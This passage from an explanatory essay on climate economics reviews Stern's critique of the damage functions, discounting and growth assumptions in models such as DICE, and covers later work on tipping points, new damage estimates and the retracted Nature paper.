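At 5°C of warming, 0.002838 × 5² is 0.071, so the loss is 1 − 1/1.071, or 6.6 percent of output. At 19°C, 0.002838 × 19² is 1.025, so the loss is 1 − 1/2.025, or 50.6 percent.

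Stern took the example of 19°C from *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty* (Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno, 2010). He thought warming of that size, or much less, could mean complete human extinction. He also cited work by the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber on the combination of heat and humidity at which the human body can no longer cool itself. Warming of 11 or 12°C would bring the places where most people now live to this limit. The DICE formula estimates a loss of 29 percent of output at 12°C. With 2 percent annual growth for a century, people would still be about five times as rich as we are, even with those places uninhabitable.

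The other models gave similarly mild results. In FUND, a rise of 5°C cost only 1 or 2 percent of GDP. Stern admitted in a footnote that the Review's own model, PAGE, had the same fault. In its worst case, warming of over 8°C by 2200 caused a loss of just 35 percent. The Review typically assumed growth of 1.3 percent a year, which without climate damage would make people about twelve times as rich in 2200 as in 2006. Even in the worst case, they would be about eight times as rich.

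The coefficient 0.002838 comes from a single estimate. Nordhaus judged that 2.5°C of warming would cost 1.77 percent of world output, and he assumed that damage rises with the square of temperature. Dividing 0.0177 by 2.5² gives roughly 0.0028, which determines the rest of the curve. The 1.77 percent is a net figure that subtracts the value people would place on warmer weather from the harm. Ackerman and colleagues could not find a clear explanation for why he used the square.

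They showed how much depends on the exponent by raising it and keeping the coefficient the same. With an exponent of 3, half of output is lost at about 7°C instead of 19°C, and with an exponent of 4 at about 4.5°C. This exaggerates the effect a little, because it also raises the loss at 2.5°C, from 1.7 to 4.2 percent with an exponent of 3. If we adjust the coefficient so that all three curves match Nordhaus's estimate at 2.5°C, they still differ widely at higher temperatures. Half of output is then lost at about 9.6°C with an exponent of 3 and 6.9°C with an exponent of 4.

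Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, was blunter than Stern, calling the damage functions in most of these models "completely made up", with no basis in theory or data. Economists have some data on how the weather affects crops and deaths, but only from small changes over short periods, and nobody has observed an economy for decades after a 5°C rise. Modellers therefore choose parameters that match common opinion about the damage from 2 to 4°C of warming. Nordhaus, for example, cited an IPCC statement that 4°C might cost 1 to 5 percent of GDP, but the IPCC had taken those figures from a survey of models like his.

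Nordhaus largely conceded the point about high temperatures. He wrote in a private message, which Stern printed with his permission, that there was not enough evidence to extrapolate reliably above 3°C. Modellers need damage figures for higher temperatures to run the model. Nordhaus called these figures "placeholders" and said modellers should vary them to see how much their results change.

This is a reasonable defence of how he built DICE, and it answers most of the objection from the 19°C example, since a formula that gives absurd results at 19°C can still be useful at 2°C. It is a weaker defence of using DICE to choose a policy. Warming in Nordhaus's optimal run reaches 2.6°C by 2100 and keeps rising, so the calculation soon has to use the placeholders. Estimates of the damage from unchecked emissions depend on them much more. Stern also argued that we should doubt the models' damage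 estimates even at 3°C, because the world may not have been that warm for about 3 million years.

### A narrow range of risks

Most of these models used a single best guess for each uncertain quantity. PAGE used ranges, but Stern said Hope had largely chosen them to span the results of existing models, so they were narrow too. Stern thought the models could produce futures as bad as the science suggested only if modellers ran them many times with wide distributions for growth, temperature and damage.

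Two experiments with DICE suggest that wide distributions for one or two inputs may not be enough. Nordhaus had run the model 100 times with eight uncertain inputs. People were richer in the warmer futures, because fast growth raised both incomes and emissions, and the climate damage was too mild to reverse this. Ackerman and colleagues then tried much wider distributions and up to 500,000 random draws. They gave climate sensitivity a 1% chance of exceeding 10°C and let the damage exponent range from 1 to 5. The average results hardly changed. The lowest consumption per head over 600 years was $6,610 on average, compared with $6,620 in the standard version, where consumption never falls below its starting level. The best time to end emissions was after about 180 years instead of 200.

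Some disastrous cases were not visible in the averages. When the exponent was 4 or 5 and the climate sensitivity was also high, consumption collapsed and the best policy was to end emissions within a few decades. With an exponent of 2 or 3, consumption never fell below its starting level, even with a climate sensitivity of 10°C. A wide distribution for temperature therefore makes little difference to consumption in DICE unless the damage function is also steep.

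The average depends on how likely the steep damage functions are, but the researchers had no evidence about this and described their distribution for the exponent as arbitrary. Pindyck later made this a general objection to Stern's approach in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015). He argued that if we know almost nothing about a relationship, attaching a probability distribution to it and running the model thousands of times "would buy us nothing".

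### Fat tails and the middle of the distribution

Weitzman had a different reason for thinking the worst cases should decide the matter. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes declines more slowly than exponentially. In a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, an outcome more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 700 times less likely than one more than two above it. Moving from four to eight reduces the probability by a further factor of about 50 billion. In a fat-tailed distribution where the probability falls with the cube of the distance, each doubling of the distance reduces the probability only by a factor of eight.

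There is a physical reason to expect something like this for the climate sensitivity. Warming causes changes that produce more warming, such as melting ice that had reflected sunlight. Pindyck explained the effect with a simple model by the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, in which

λ = λ₀/(1 − f)

Here λ₀ is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause without feedbacks, f is the strength of the feedbacks and λ is the climate sensitivity. If λ₀ is 1.2°C, a common estimate, then λ is 3°C when f is 0.6, 6°C when f is 0.8 and 12°C when f is 0.9. Scientists do not know f well, and if it is modestly higher than they estimate, a climate sensitivity that seemed manageable could be terrible.

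Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a more general reason, which is that we learn about extreme outcomes from limited evidence. As Ackerman and colleagues put it, someone who never has more than 100 useful observations cannot learn much about the worst one percent of cases. Allowing for this ignorance makes the tail of the distribution fatter. Weitzman called his main result the dismal theorem. It concerns the expected damage, which we get by multiplying the damage from each possible climate sensitivity x by its probability and adding up:

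E[D] = ∫ D(x)p(x)dx

Suppose damage grows exponentially with x. If p(x) is a normal distribution, the probability eventually shrinks faster than the damage grows, so the expected damage is finite. But if p(x) has a fat tail, as Student's t distribution does, the damage eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected damage is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis would then justify paying any price for a small reduction in emissions, so it couldn't help us choose a policy.

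The theorem holds only if damage is unlimited and the distribution has a fat tail. In DICE people can never lose more than all their output, and in the experiment by Ackerman and colleagues the average loss did not keep rising as they added more runs. Pindyck had also shown that a fat tail alone need not make emissions cuts very valuable. Weitzman described the critical question as how fast the probability of a catastrophe falls compared with how fast the harm grows. The dismal theorem does not settle that question for the climate, but it does show that the result of a cost-benefit calculation can depend almost entirely on the part of the distribution about which we have the least evidence.

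Stern praised this work but thought the emphasis on tails was misleading because it makes the danger sound remote. If there is a 20 to 60 percent chance of passing 4°C, then 4°C is in the middle of the distribution. He thought 4°C could already be disastrous and that "the tail is even worse."

Stern and Weitzman disagreed about whether the case for strong action depends on unlikely extremes. In his 2013 paper, Weitzman wrote that uncertainty about economic growth probably dwarfs climate damage in the middle of the distribution, and that climate change dominates only in the extreme cases. If Weitzman is right, the case for strong action depends on small probabilities that nobody can measure. Stern's case avoids this problem because many climate scientists would accept his probabilities for 4°C of warming. But he then has to show that 4°C would be catastrophic, and his evidence was geological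 and historical. That evidence makes catastrophe at 4°C a serious possibility but doesn't establish how likely it is.

### Discount rates when people grow poorer

Assuming growth also affects how much weight the models give future damage, since most of the discount rate, s = δ + ηg, usually comes from the growth term, ηg. Modellers who take growth as given therefore make future losses look small in two ways. They assume future people will be rich enough to bear the losses, and they discount the losses because those people will be rich.

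If people become poorer, g is negative and the discount rate can be negative too. With the Review's values of δ = 0.1 percent and η = 1, a fall in consumption of 1 percent a year gives a rate of 0.1 − 1, or −0.9 percent. At that rate, a loss of 100 a century from now has a present value of about 247, compared with 25 at the Review's usual rate of 1.4 percent. Stern argued that we cannot infer the right rate for such a future from market interest rates, because they reflect short-term private decisions by people who expect growth to continue. The rate should also differ between goods. If clean water becomes very scarce, a litre of it a century from now could be worth more than a litre today, even if people have plenty of other things.

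This matters even if decline is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that consumption grows by 2 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it shrinks by 1 percent, with the same δ and η. With continuous compounding, a benefit of 100 that arrives in a century in either case is worth about 12 today if consumption grows and about 246 if it shrinks. The probability-weighted average is about 36, three times the value with growth alone, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the 10 percent chance of decline.

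Weitzman reached a similar result while still using market rates. After inflation, American shares had returned about 7 percent a year and safe government debt about 1 percent. He divided the benefits of cutting emissions into a part that rises and falls with the economy, which he discounted at 7 percent, and a part that people would receive even in a catastrophe, which he discounted at 1 percent. If a third of the benefits rise and fall with the economy, the combined discount rate starts at 3 percent. For benefits a century away, the combined rate is only 1.4 percent, because the part discounted at 7 percent is worth almost nothing today.

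In 2010 a US government working group used DICE, FUND and PAGE with a constant discount rate of 3 percent to estimate the social cost of carbon at $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had the calculation repeated with his declining rate and got $183. When he assumed that five-sixths of the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall with the economy, the figure was $45. He admitted that nobody knows the right fraction. The standard models imply that it is more than half, because they treat damage as a percentage of output, which makes the damage largest when people are rich. But someone who gives more weight to climate catastrophes will see emissions cuts as insurance that helps when people are poor.

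Weitzman's calculation raised the result almost ninefold, even though it kept the damage estimates that Stern objected to. Stern said the government's $21, which it had recently raised to about $35, was far better than nothing, but he worried that such estimates were very sensitive to their assumptions and probably much too low. He also worried about the targets that economists took from the models. Nordhaus's work pointed to a concentration of about 650 ppm CO2e, which, according to Stern's 2008 table, carried a 58 percent chance of warming eventually passing 4°C.

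### Counting deaths as lost output

Stern also objected to measuring catastrophes in GDP, even if the damage functions and discount rates were perfect. China's recorded GDP fell by 4 or 5 percent a year during the Great Leap Forward and the famine of 1958 to 1962, while 20 to 30 million people died, perhaps more. Europe's GDP during the Second World War is likewise a poor measure of the harm from a war that killed more than 50 million people.

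Some modellers deal with this by giving each life a price and adding the deaths to the economic loss. Stern thought this method raised serious philosophical problems and hid them inside a single number. He preferred to describe possible deaths, damage to nature and lost income each in their own terms. He accepted that this would make "simple-minded optimization" harder, since a computer cannot search for the best policy without one quantity to maximize.

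The Stern Review had done something close to what Stern was now criticizing, since its team had to put a price on health and the environment to include them in the fuller estimates of lost consumption. Separate accounts would have shown readers how much of the extra loss was illness and death. But a government choosing between a costly policy and a cheaper one that lets more people die still has to weigh deaths against money. Stern's proposal makes that judgment visible and leaves it to policymakers instead of modellers, but he did not explain how they should make it.

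### Better models or simpler ones

Pindyck agreed with much of Stern's criticism but wanted to abandon the models altogether. He said we can learn "very little" from them about climate policy. The growth rate, the discount rate and the damage function are all open to argument, so a modeller can get almost any answer by choosing suitable inputs. He said, for example, that Nordhaus and the Stern Review would each have reached the other's conclusion with the other's assumptions. (He put the Review's social cost of carbon above $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Its own figure was $85, so he may have used the figure per tonne of carbon by mistake.) He also agreed with critics who thought the Review's assumptions were mostly outside the usual range.

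He proposed a simpler calculation, which he compared to studies of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts had no data on how likely such a war was, but they could describe how it might plausibly start and how bad it might be, and this helped them judge the value of arms control. For the climate, economists and scientists would agree on a plausible range of catastrophes, expressed as a loss of productive capital or GDP, and on rough probabilities for them. They would then calculate the present value of avoiding these catastrophes. If that value was large for any reasonable discount rate, it would justify strong action. In the meantime, he thought governments could start with a carbon tax at about the official figure of $21 or $33 and adjust it as they learned more.

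Although Pindyck was harsher than Stern about the models, he was less hostile to cost-benefit analysis. His alternative still multiplies probabilities by losses, discounts the result and compares it with the cost of action. He drops the long chain of equations because it gives a false impression of precision. Stern quoted the economist Frank Hahn's remark that "a model is just a sentence in an argument". He wanted to keep building many different models, as long as economists used them with more judgment.

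Pindyck's method lets everyone see where the guesses are. It would also avoid the assumption that growth continues whatever happens, since the catastrophes he considers destroy the capital that future growth depends on. But the result would depend directly on the probabilities that experts chose, so experts who disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 20 percent would also disagree about policy. Stern's more realistic models would have the same problem, because they would need the same guesses, spread over more equations.

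### The call for risk management

Stern ended with advice for researchers. Scientists should describe a world 4°C warmer as well as they can, even if they have to speculate, because they can do it better than anyone else. Researchers who study how warming affects people should begin with the effects most likely to kill or displace them. Economists should stop assuming that warming affects only current output, and should allow for a future in which people are much poorer and hundreds of millions have to move.

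Stern thought governments would have to make policy while researchers were still improving the models, because carbon dioxide is very hard to remove from the air once emitted, and power stations and cities built for fossil fuels last for decades. He said governments should treat climate policy as "a risk-management problem of immense proportions", and he called it irresponsible to act as if the dominant economic models gave a sensible central estimate.

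The paper says little about how to manage the risk. Stern wrote that presenting the problem this way would probably point strongly towards a rapid move to a low-carbon economy, but he did not say how rapid, what chance of passing 4°C would be acceptable, or how much reducing that chance would be worth. In the Ely Lecture he had named a maximum concentration and the cost of staying below it, but in 2013 he gave neither. Even a reader who accepted all his criticisms of the models could not use the paper to choose between 450 and 550 ppm.

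## Tests of Stern's criticisms since 2014

Soon after his 2013 paper, Stern tested its criticisms on a model. In *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, Dietz and Stern (2015) changed the assumptions about growth, damage and climate risk in the 2010 version of Nordhaus's DICE, then recalculated the best path of emissions cuts. They kept Nordhaus's discounting, with δ at 1.5 percent and η at 1.5. When consumption grows by 2 percent a year, those values give a discount rate of 4.5 percent, about three times the Stern Review's. Stern thought this rate much too high, but using it meant that critics could not attribute the results to a low discount rate, as they had with the Review's conclusions.

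### Three changes to DICE

In standard DICE, warming reduces each year's output but leaves productivity to grow at its usual pace. Dietz and Stern built two versions in which warming also does lasting harm. In the first, it destroys capital:

Y = (1 − D_Y)(1 − Λ)AK^0.6 L^0.7

K′ = (1 − D_K)(1 − 0.1)K + I

Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour and I is investment. Warming takes a share D_Y of this year's output, and cutting emissions costs a share Λ. Next year's capital, K′, is new investment plus what remains of this year's capital after a tenth wears out and warming destroys a further share D_K. The usual exponent on capital is 0.3. Dietz and Stern doubled it because they assumed that firms learn from one another's investments, so an economy that loses capital also loses know-how.

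In the second version, warming leaves capital alone and erodes productivity:

A′ = (1 − D_A)(1 − 0.01)A + c₁I^c₂

The last term represents what people learn from new investment. Dietz and Stern chose c₁ and c₂ so that output would match standard DICE if climate damage and the cost of emissions cuts were both zero.

They assigned 30 percent of climate damage to capital in the first version and 5 percent to productivity in the second. In DICE, 3°C of warming reduces output by about 2.5 percent, so the second version lowers productivity by about 0.12 percent a year. That loss lasts longer than a loss of capital because productivity depreciates at 1 percent a year and capital at 10 percent. They had very little evidence for the 5 percent figure, and other researchers had tried values from 1 to 100 percent.

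The second change was to the damage function, which became

D(T) = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.00284T² + pT^6.754)

When p is zero, this is Nordhaus's formula. Weitzman had suggested the extra term and set p so that 6°C of warming would destroy half of output. Dietz and Stern added a "high damage" curve, on which 4°C of warming would destroy half of output. The table gives the percentage of output lost on each curve.

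| Warming | Standard DICE | Weitzman | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3°C | 2.5 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 4°C | 4.3 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 6°C | 9.3 | 50 | 94 |

The damage curves give nearly the same losses at 2°C, so we cannot use studies of mild warming to determine which is right. Dietz and Stern thought that losing half of output at 4°C was at least as plausible as losing 4 percent. Their evidence was how long ago the world was last that warm, and they had no economic data to support the estimate.

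Finally, they stopped treating the climate sensitivity as a known 3°C. They first tried 1.5°C and 6°C, then drew 500 values from a probability distribution that they had fitted to the IPCC's 2013 assessment. In this distribution, the chance that the sensitivity exceeds x is

P(S > x) = 1/(1 + (x/2.6)^4.2)

The median is 2.6°C, the mean is 2.9°C, and there is about a 3 percent chance of exceeding 6°C. The tail is fat, but not unusually so among published estimates.

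### The carbon prices and emissions cuts

Without a climate policy, people in standard DICE are more than 15 times as rich in 2205 as in 2005. The figure falls to 13.3 times if warming damages capital, and to 11.4 times if it damages productivity. Adding Weitzman's damage curve lowers these figures to 8.3 and 5.8. With the high-damage curve, consumption per head peaks before the end of this century and then falls to about its present level or lower. So people in DICE can become poorer if warming harms the sources of growth and damage rises steeply.

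The next table gives the optimal policies. Carbon prices are for 2015, in 2012 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. The cuts are percentages of baseline emissions. They come from the runs with a random climate sensitivity, except in the first row.

| Version of DICE | Price, sensitivity 3°C | Price, random sensitivity | Cut in 2015 | Cut in 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14 | – | 16 | 27 |
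| Capital, standard damage | 24 | 22 | 20 | 47 |
| Capital, Weitzman | 29 | 32 | 25 | 63 |
| Capital, high damage | 56 | 72 | 39 | 99 |
| Productivity, standard damage | 37 | 34 | 26 | 59 |
| Productivity, Weitzman | 42 | 46 | 31 | 74 |
| Productivity, high damage | 73 | 103 | 48 | 100 |

The paper's main result was a carbon price of $32 to $103 in 2015, rising to $82 to $260 within two decades. That range excludes the rows with standard damage. A permit to emit a tonne in the European Union cost about $8 when the London School of Economics released the paper in June 2014 (Hope 2014, *Lord Stern says economic models of climate change need better climate science*).

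The change to growth raises the price more than steeper damage does, unless the damage is very steep. It adds $10 in the capital version and $23 in the productivity version. Weitzman's curve then adds only $5 to either, while the high-damage curve adds $32 or $36, depending on the version. These comparisons are not a strict ranking, because Dietz and Stern tried steeper damage only on top of the new growth models, so their tables don't show its effect in standard DICE.

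Making the climate sensitivity random had the smallest effect on the carbon price. With Nordhaus's damage function it lowered the price slightly, because more than half of the values drawn were below 3°C and the function assigns little damage to the high ones. It raised the price a lot only with the high-damage curve. Ackerman and colleagues had found much the same in 2010. Stern's complaint that modellers use too narrow a range of risks is therefore weaker than his complaints about growth and damage, at least for the one risk he tested.

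Optimal warming peaks at about 3.5°C on average in standard DICE, with a substantial chance of much more. It peaks at about 2.5°C in the capital version with Nordhaus's damage function, and at about 2°C or less in every other version.

### An optimizing model that supports strong action

These results helped Stern in his argument with Nordhaus but complicated his argument against optimization. He had shown that DICE supports limiting warming to about 2°C if the model allows for lasting harm from warming, even with a discount rate he thought too high. A defender of optimization can accept all of this and reply that the inputs were at fault, so economists should improve the growth equation and the damage function and keep using the model.

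But in the capital version of DICE with a random climate sensitivity, switching from standard to high damage more than triples the carbon price, from $22 to $72, and nobody can check which damage curve is right. Dietz and Stern chose those curves by judging how bad 4°C or 6°C of warming would be. That judgment could be used to choose a temperature limit directly, as Stern had done in 2008. The optimization adds a carbon price and a timetable, but even those are doubtful because DICE leaves out the cost of changing the energy system quickly, so Dietz and Stern warned readers to treat the high end of their range with caution.

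Other critics thought that better inputs would not be enough. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) argues that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse, however extreme the damage, because it always settles on a single equilibrium. Consumption can fall a long way, as the high-damage runs showed, but it falls along an orderly path, with people still saving a fixed share of their income. A modeller cannot add the failure of banks, states or food markets to DICE by changing a coefficient.

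### How much warming slows growth

Dietz and Stern assumed how much damage would fall on capital and productivity. *Temperature impacts on economic growth warrant stringent mitigation policy* (Moore and Diaz, 2015) instead used other economists' estimates of how much growth had slowed in unusually warm years, especially in poor countries. Moore and Diaz added this effect to DICE by making warming reduce productivity growth and wear out capital faster. The optimal policy then eliminated emissions in the near future and kept warming below 2°C. Their social cost of carbon was several times larger than earlier estimates.

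They also found that much smaller cuts would be optimal if countries become less sensitive to heat as they grow richer, and past data cannot settle whether they will. In *Social cost of climate change too low, scientists say* (2015), Delavane Diaz cautioned that the rapid cuts might not be optimal, partly because the model included the effect of warming on growth but not the possibility that cutting emissions would also slow growth.

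Since then, the evidence has moved away from the most extreme form of growth damage, in which one hot year permanently lowers a country's growth path. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that can mix the two assumptions in any proportion. If warming affected only growth rates, the social cost of carbon would be thousands of dollars a tonne, compared with $52 in the main version without tipping points, which gave both assumptions equal weight. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) replied to critics in *Reply to Keen et al* that the latest evidence did not support the growth-only extreme.

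The extreme version also gives strange results when researchers project it far ahead. Small yearly effects compound, so cold countries can gain enormously from warming while hot ones lose everything. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses damage functions of this kind and has to cap a country's gain from warming at 500 percent of its GDP. It then looks for emissions cuts that would hold up across several damage functions, including the one in the latest DICE. As its title indicates, this approach called for faster cuts.

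Stern was right that the assumption about growth can decide the answer. It is still unclear whether warming will slow growth for long. The data come from temperature changes of about a degree that lasted a few years. They are evidence against permanent growth effects from ordinary hot years, but they can't show whether 4°C of warming would cause the war, mass migration and abandonment of whole regions that led Stern to expect growth to fail.

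### Tipping points

Dietz and colleagues also tried to include some of the dangers Stern had said the models left out, such as thawing permafrost and collapsing ice sheets. They found 52 papers that modelled the economic effects of at least one climate tipping point, and 21 of these had a realistic basis in physical science. They copied the equations for eight tipping points from those papers into one model and ran it 10,000 times.

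Together the eight tipping points raised the average social cost of carbon by 24.5 percent, from about $52 to $65 a tonne. More than half of the increase came from methane frozen under the seabed, which added 13.1 percent, and most of the rest came from thawing permafrost, which added 8.4 percent. Melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet added 2.9 percent, and dieback of the Amazon added 0.1 percent. A slowdown of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe reduced the total by 1.4 percent, because it would cool some countries that were getting hotter.

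The results vary widely around the averages. When Dietz and colleagues also varied the emissions scenarios and other assumptions, tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by an average of 42.8 percent and at least doubled it in about a tenth of the runs. Methane release from the sea bed alone could add 4 to 49 percent, depending on how much escapes.

Steve Keen and other critics replied that these numbers could not be reconciled with the scientific literature. Dietz and colleagues thought the critics had partly misread a graph, mistaking the extra damage from tipping points for the total damage from climate change. But they agreed that their figures were "probable underestimates", as they had already written in 2021. The Amazon figure, for example, counts only the carbon that the dying forest would release, equal to about five years of emissions from fossil fuels and industry. It leaves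 out other costs, such as lost rainfall and lost species, because no economist had estimated them. Stern had objected to treating unestimated costs as zero, though here the researchers openly admitted doing so.

So far, adding tipping points one at a time has not multiplied the social cost of carbon the way steeper damage or slower growth can. This is weak evidence against Stern's belief that the missing science would make an enormous difference, because the effects that economists have not yet priced may be the largest ones.

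### Nordhaus's revised model

Nordhaus used the tipping-point estimate when he next revised DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, put the damage from 3°C of warming at 3.1 percent of output. Of this, 1.6 points came from a survey of published studies, 1 point from the work of Dietz and colleagues on tipping points, and 0.5 from a judgment about effects that the studies had left out. At 4.5°C the estimated loss is 7 percent. These damages are almost twice as large as those in the 2016 version.

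This is a partial concession to Stern. Nordhaus now explicitly allows for missing risks, and he and Barrage warn that their formula is not suitable above 4°C. They did not follow Stern on the main structural points. In their model, damage still rises with the square of temperature, and warming still does not affect the pace of technological improvement.

Their optimal policy cuts emissions by 39 percent from the baseline in 2050 and 84 percent in 2100. Warming in 2100 reaches 2.6°C under that policy and 3.6°C under current policies. The social cost of carbon for 2020, in 2019 dollars, is $66 a tonne with current policies and $50 on the optimal path. It rises to $124 with a damage function three times as steep, taken from another survey of the literature. The discount rate matters more, since a constant rate of 5 percent gives $32 and a rate of 1 percent gives $485.

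A 2°C limit passes Barrage and Nordhaus's cost-benefit test only with the steeper damage function or with a low discount rate, such as 2 percent. But the limit costs little even on their own assumptions. The optimal path is worth $120 trillion more than current policies, and the 2°C path $107 trillion more. The difference of about $12 trillion is only 0.2 percent of the present value of all future consumption. Someone who distrusts the damage function could treat it as the insurance premium that Dietz and Stern described in 2008. The premium would be higher in practice, since the model assumes that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price.

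Other cost-benefit modelers had already endorsed a limit of about 2°C. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, published in 2020, used the 2013 version of DICE with a damage estimate from historical data. So the claim that cost-benefit models support only modest cuts was fair in 2008 but no longer holds for the whole field.

### Damage from a warmer planet

The largest recent estimates come from *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2024), published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026. Earlier studies compared how countries' output changed in years when each was unusually warm, so they could not detect anything that affected all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig looked at years when the whole planet was unusually warm for natural reasons, such as El Niño. A warmer planet, and especially a warmer ocean, brings more droughts, extreme winds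 and heavy rain, even to places that are not unusually warm.

They used data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, and a second set for 43 countries starting in 1860. In the larger group, a global temperature shock of 1°C was followed six years later by a 14 percent loss of world GDP per head, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent. Such shocks partly fade, so a permanent rise of 1°C should do more harm. In the January 2026 version of the paper, they estimated that harm at over 20 percent of world GDP.

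Bilal and Känzig estimate the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 a tonne, with an interval from $399 to $2,015. Even $399 is more than twice the $185 estimated in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, a leading study from 2022. When Bilal and Känzig repeated their work with each country's own temperature, they got $149, so the difference comes from the choice of temperature measure.

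If they are right, Stern was right that earlier models grossly underestimated the damage from warming, but wrong about part of the reason. They attribute the low estimates to the use of local temperature data, not to incomplete economics. Their own model is about as simple as Nordhaus's, and it assumes that warming lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If the planet warms to 3°C by 2100, they expect GDP per head to be 53 percent lower than it would be without further warming. If it would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, people would still be about twice as rich in 2100 as in 2024.

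There are good reasons for caution, since natural swings in global temperature are small and brief, and Bilal and Känzig have to extend the results to a large, permanent change. With only one planet to study, it is also hard to rule out that something else affected the world economy in the warm years, though they tried many ways of checking. They conclude that world GDP would be more than 20 percent higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. It may seem implausible that such a large loss went unnoticed, but they answer that it built up in small steps, hidden by ordinary economic fluctuations. In the November 2024 version of the paper, 1°C of warming reduced GDP by 12 percent and the social cost of carbon was $1,367 per tonne. The later version nearly doubled the estimated damage but slightly lowered the social cost of carbon.

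### The retracted Nature paper

Another very high estimate failed. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. They calculated that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19 percent loss of income within 26 years. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the work in its climate scenarios.

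Nature published two critiques in August 2025. One traced much of the result to faulty economic data for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from about 62 percent to 23 percent. The other argued that the true uncertainty was much wider than the original paper showed, because neighbouring regions have similar weather and economic shocks and so do not count as independent evidence.

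The three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. "We broadly agree with the issues raised," they told Retraction Watch (2025). They had corrected the data and the method, but the changes were too large for an ordinary correction, and they planned to submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They still maintained that climate damage would cost more than ambitious emissions cuts.

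The retraction does not affect Dietz and Stern's results or Bilal and Känzig's, which rest on other data. But it gives reason to doubt that better statistics will soon supply the damage function. One small country's bad data changed a projection for the whole world by a factor of nearly three, and reviewers at a leading journal missed the error. Several sources, including Nordhaus himself, now support the claim that damage is higher than his early estimates. It is still unclear how much higher, with serious estimates of the social cost of carbon running from about $50 to over $1,200 a tonne.

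### How much warming to expect

Stern's case in 2013 also depended on how hot the world was likely to get. His estimate of a 20 to 60 percent chance of eventually passing 4°C was not unusual. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the outlook when governments reached the Paris Agreement in 2015 was for around 4°C of warming.

The outlook has since improved. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), projects 2.8°C of warming this century with current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments fully carry out their pledges. A year earlier the figure for current policies was 3.1°C, though PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) notes that 0.1°C of the improvement came from a change of method. Emissions still rose by 2.3 percent in 2024.

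A rough calculation puts the chance of passing 4°C on today's path at about 11 percent. It assumes that warming is 2.8°C when the climate sensitivity is 3°C, and rises in proportion to the sensitivity. Passing 4°C would then take a sensitivity of about 4.3°C, and 11 percent is the chance of that or more in Dietz and Stern's distribution. The chance by 2100 is probably lower, because the oceans delay much of the warming when the sensitivity is high. It could be higher in later centuries if emissions continue. Stern's range of 20 to 60 percent looks too high for today's path, but this does not show that he was wrong in 2013, since governments have adopted some of the policies he asked for and clean energy has become much cheaper.

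His claims about the carbon cycle have held up only in part. In 2008 and 2013 he said the planet was absorbing less of our emissions than scientists had expected. The IPCC's 2021 assessment found that land and oceans had taken up a nearly constant share, about 56 percent, over the previous six decades. But scientists expect that share to fall if emissions stay high. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of carbon-cycle models in which 30 percent of a small pulse of carbon dioxide was still in the air after a century, and 70 percent of a very large one. They rebuilt the carbon cycle in the 2023 version of DICE to include this effect, which earlier versions had ignored.

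The best estimate of the climate sensitivity is still 3°C. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, from 1.5–4.5°C, and judged it very likely that the true value is between 2 and 5°C. This removes much of the low end of Dietz and Stern's distribution, where a quarter of the values are below 2°C, but hardly changes the high end, where 5 percent are above 5.3°C. With an updated distribution, their optimal carbon prices would probably be somewhat higher.

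The lower emissions outlook weakens Stern's argument more than the news about sinks or sensitivity does. In 2013 he disagreed with Weitzman's emphasis on unlikely extremes because 4°C was then in the middle of the distribution. Under current policies, the middle is near 3°C and 4°C is back in the tail. Anyone making Stern's case now must either give great weight to a small chance of 4°C, as Weitzman did, or show that 3°C would be a disaster. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the loss at 3°C at about 3 percent of output, while Bilal and Känzig estimate it at more than half.

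## The 2016 critique and carbon prices set to meet a target

Dietz and Stern's experiments with DICE had dealt only with the damage from warming. In *Current climate models are grossly misleading*, a short article for Nature, Stern (2016) argued that economists were underestimating this damage and also overestimating the cost of cutting emissions. Ten weeks earlier, governments had adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. So Stern was writing for governments that already had a target and needed to know how to meet it.

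In 2016, Stern repeated his 2013 criticisms of damage estimates more briefly. This time he applied them to a figure from the IPCC's latest assessment at the time, which put the loss from 2°C of warming at 0.2 to 2 percent of world GDP. The IPCC had acknowledged that such estimates rest on disputable assumptions and that many of them leave out catastrophes.

The new part of the article concerned another IPCC figure. The IPCC had used a large set of model runs to estimate that securing a 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C would leave world consumption in 2100 between 2.9 and 11.4 percent lower than under "business as usual", a future without climate policy.

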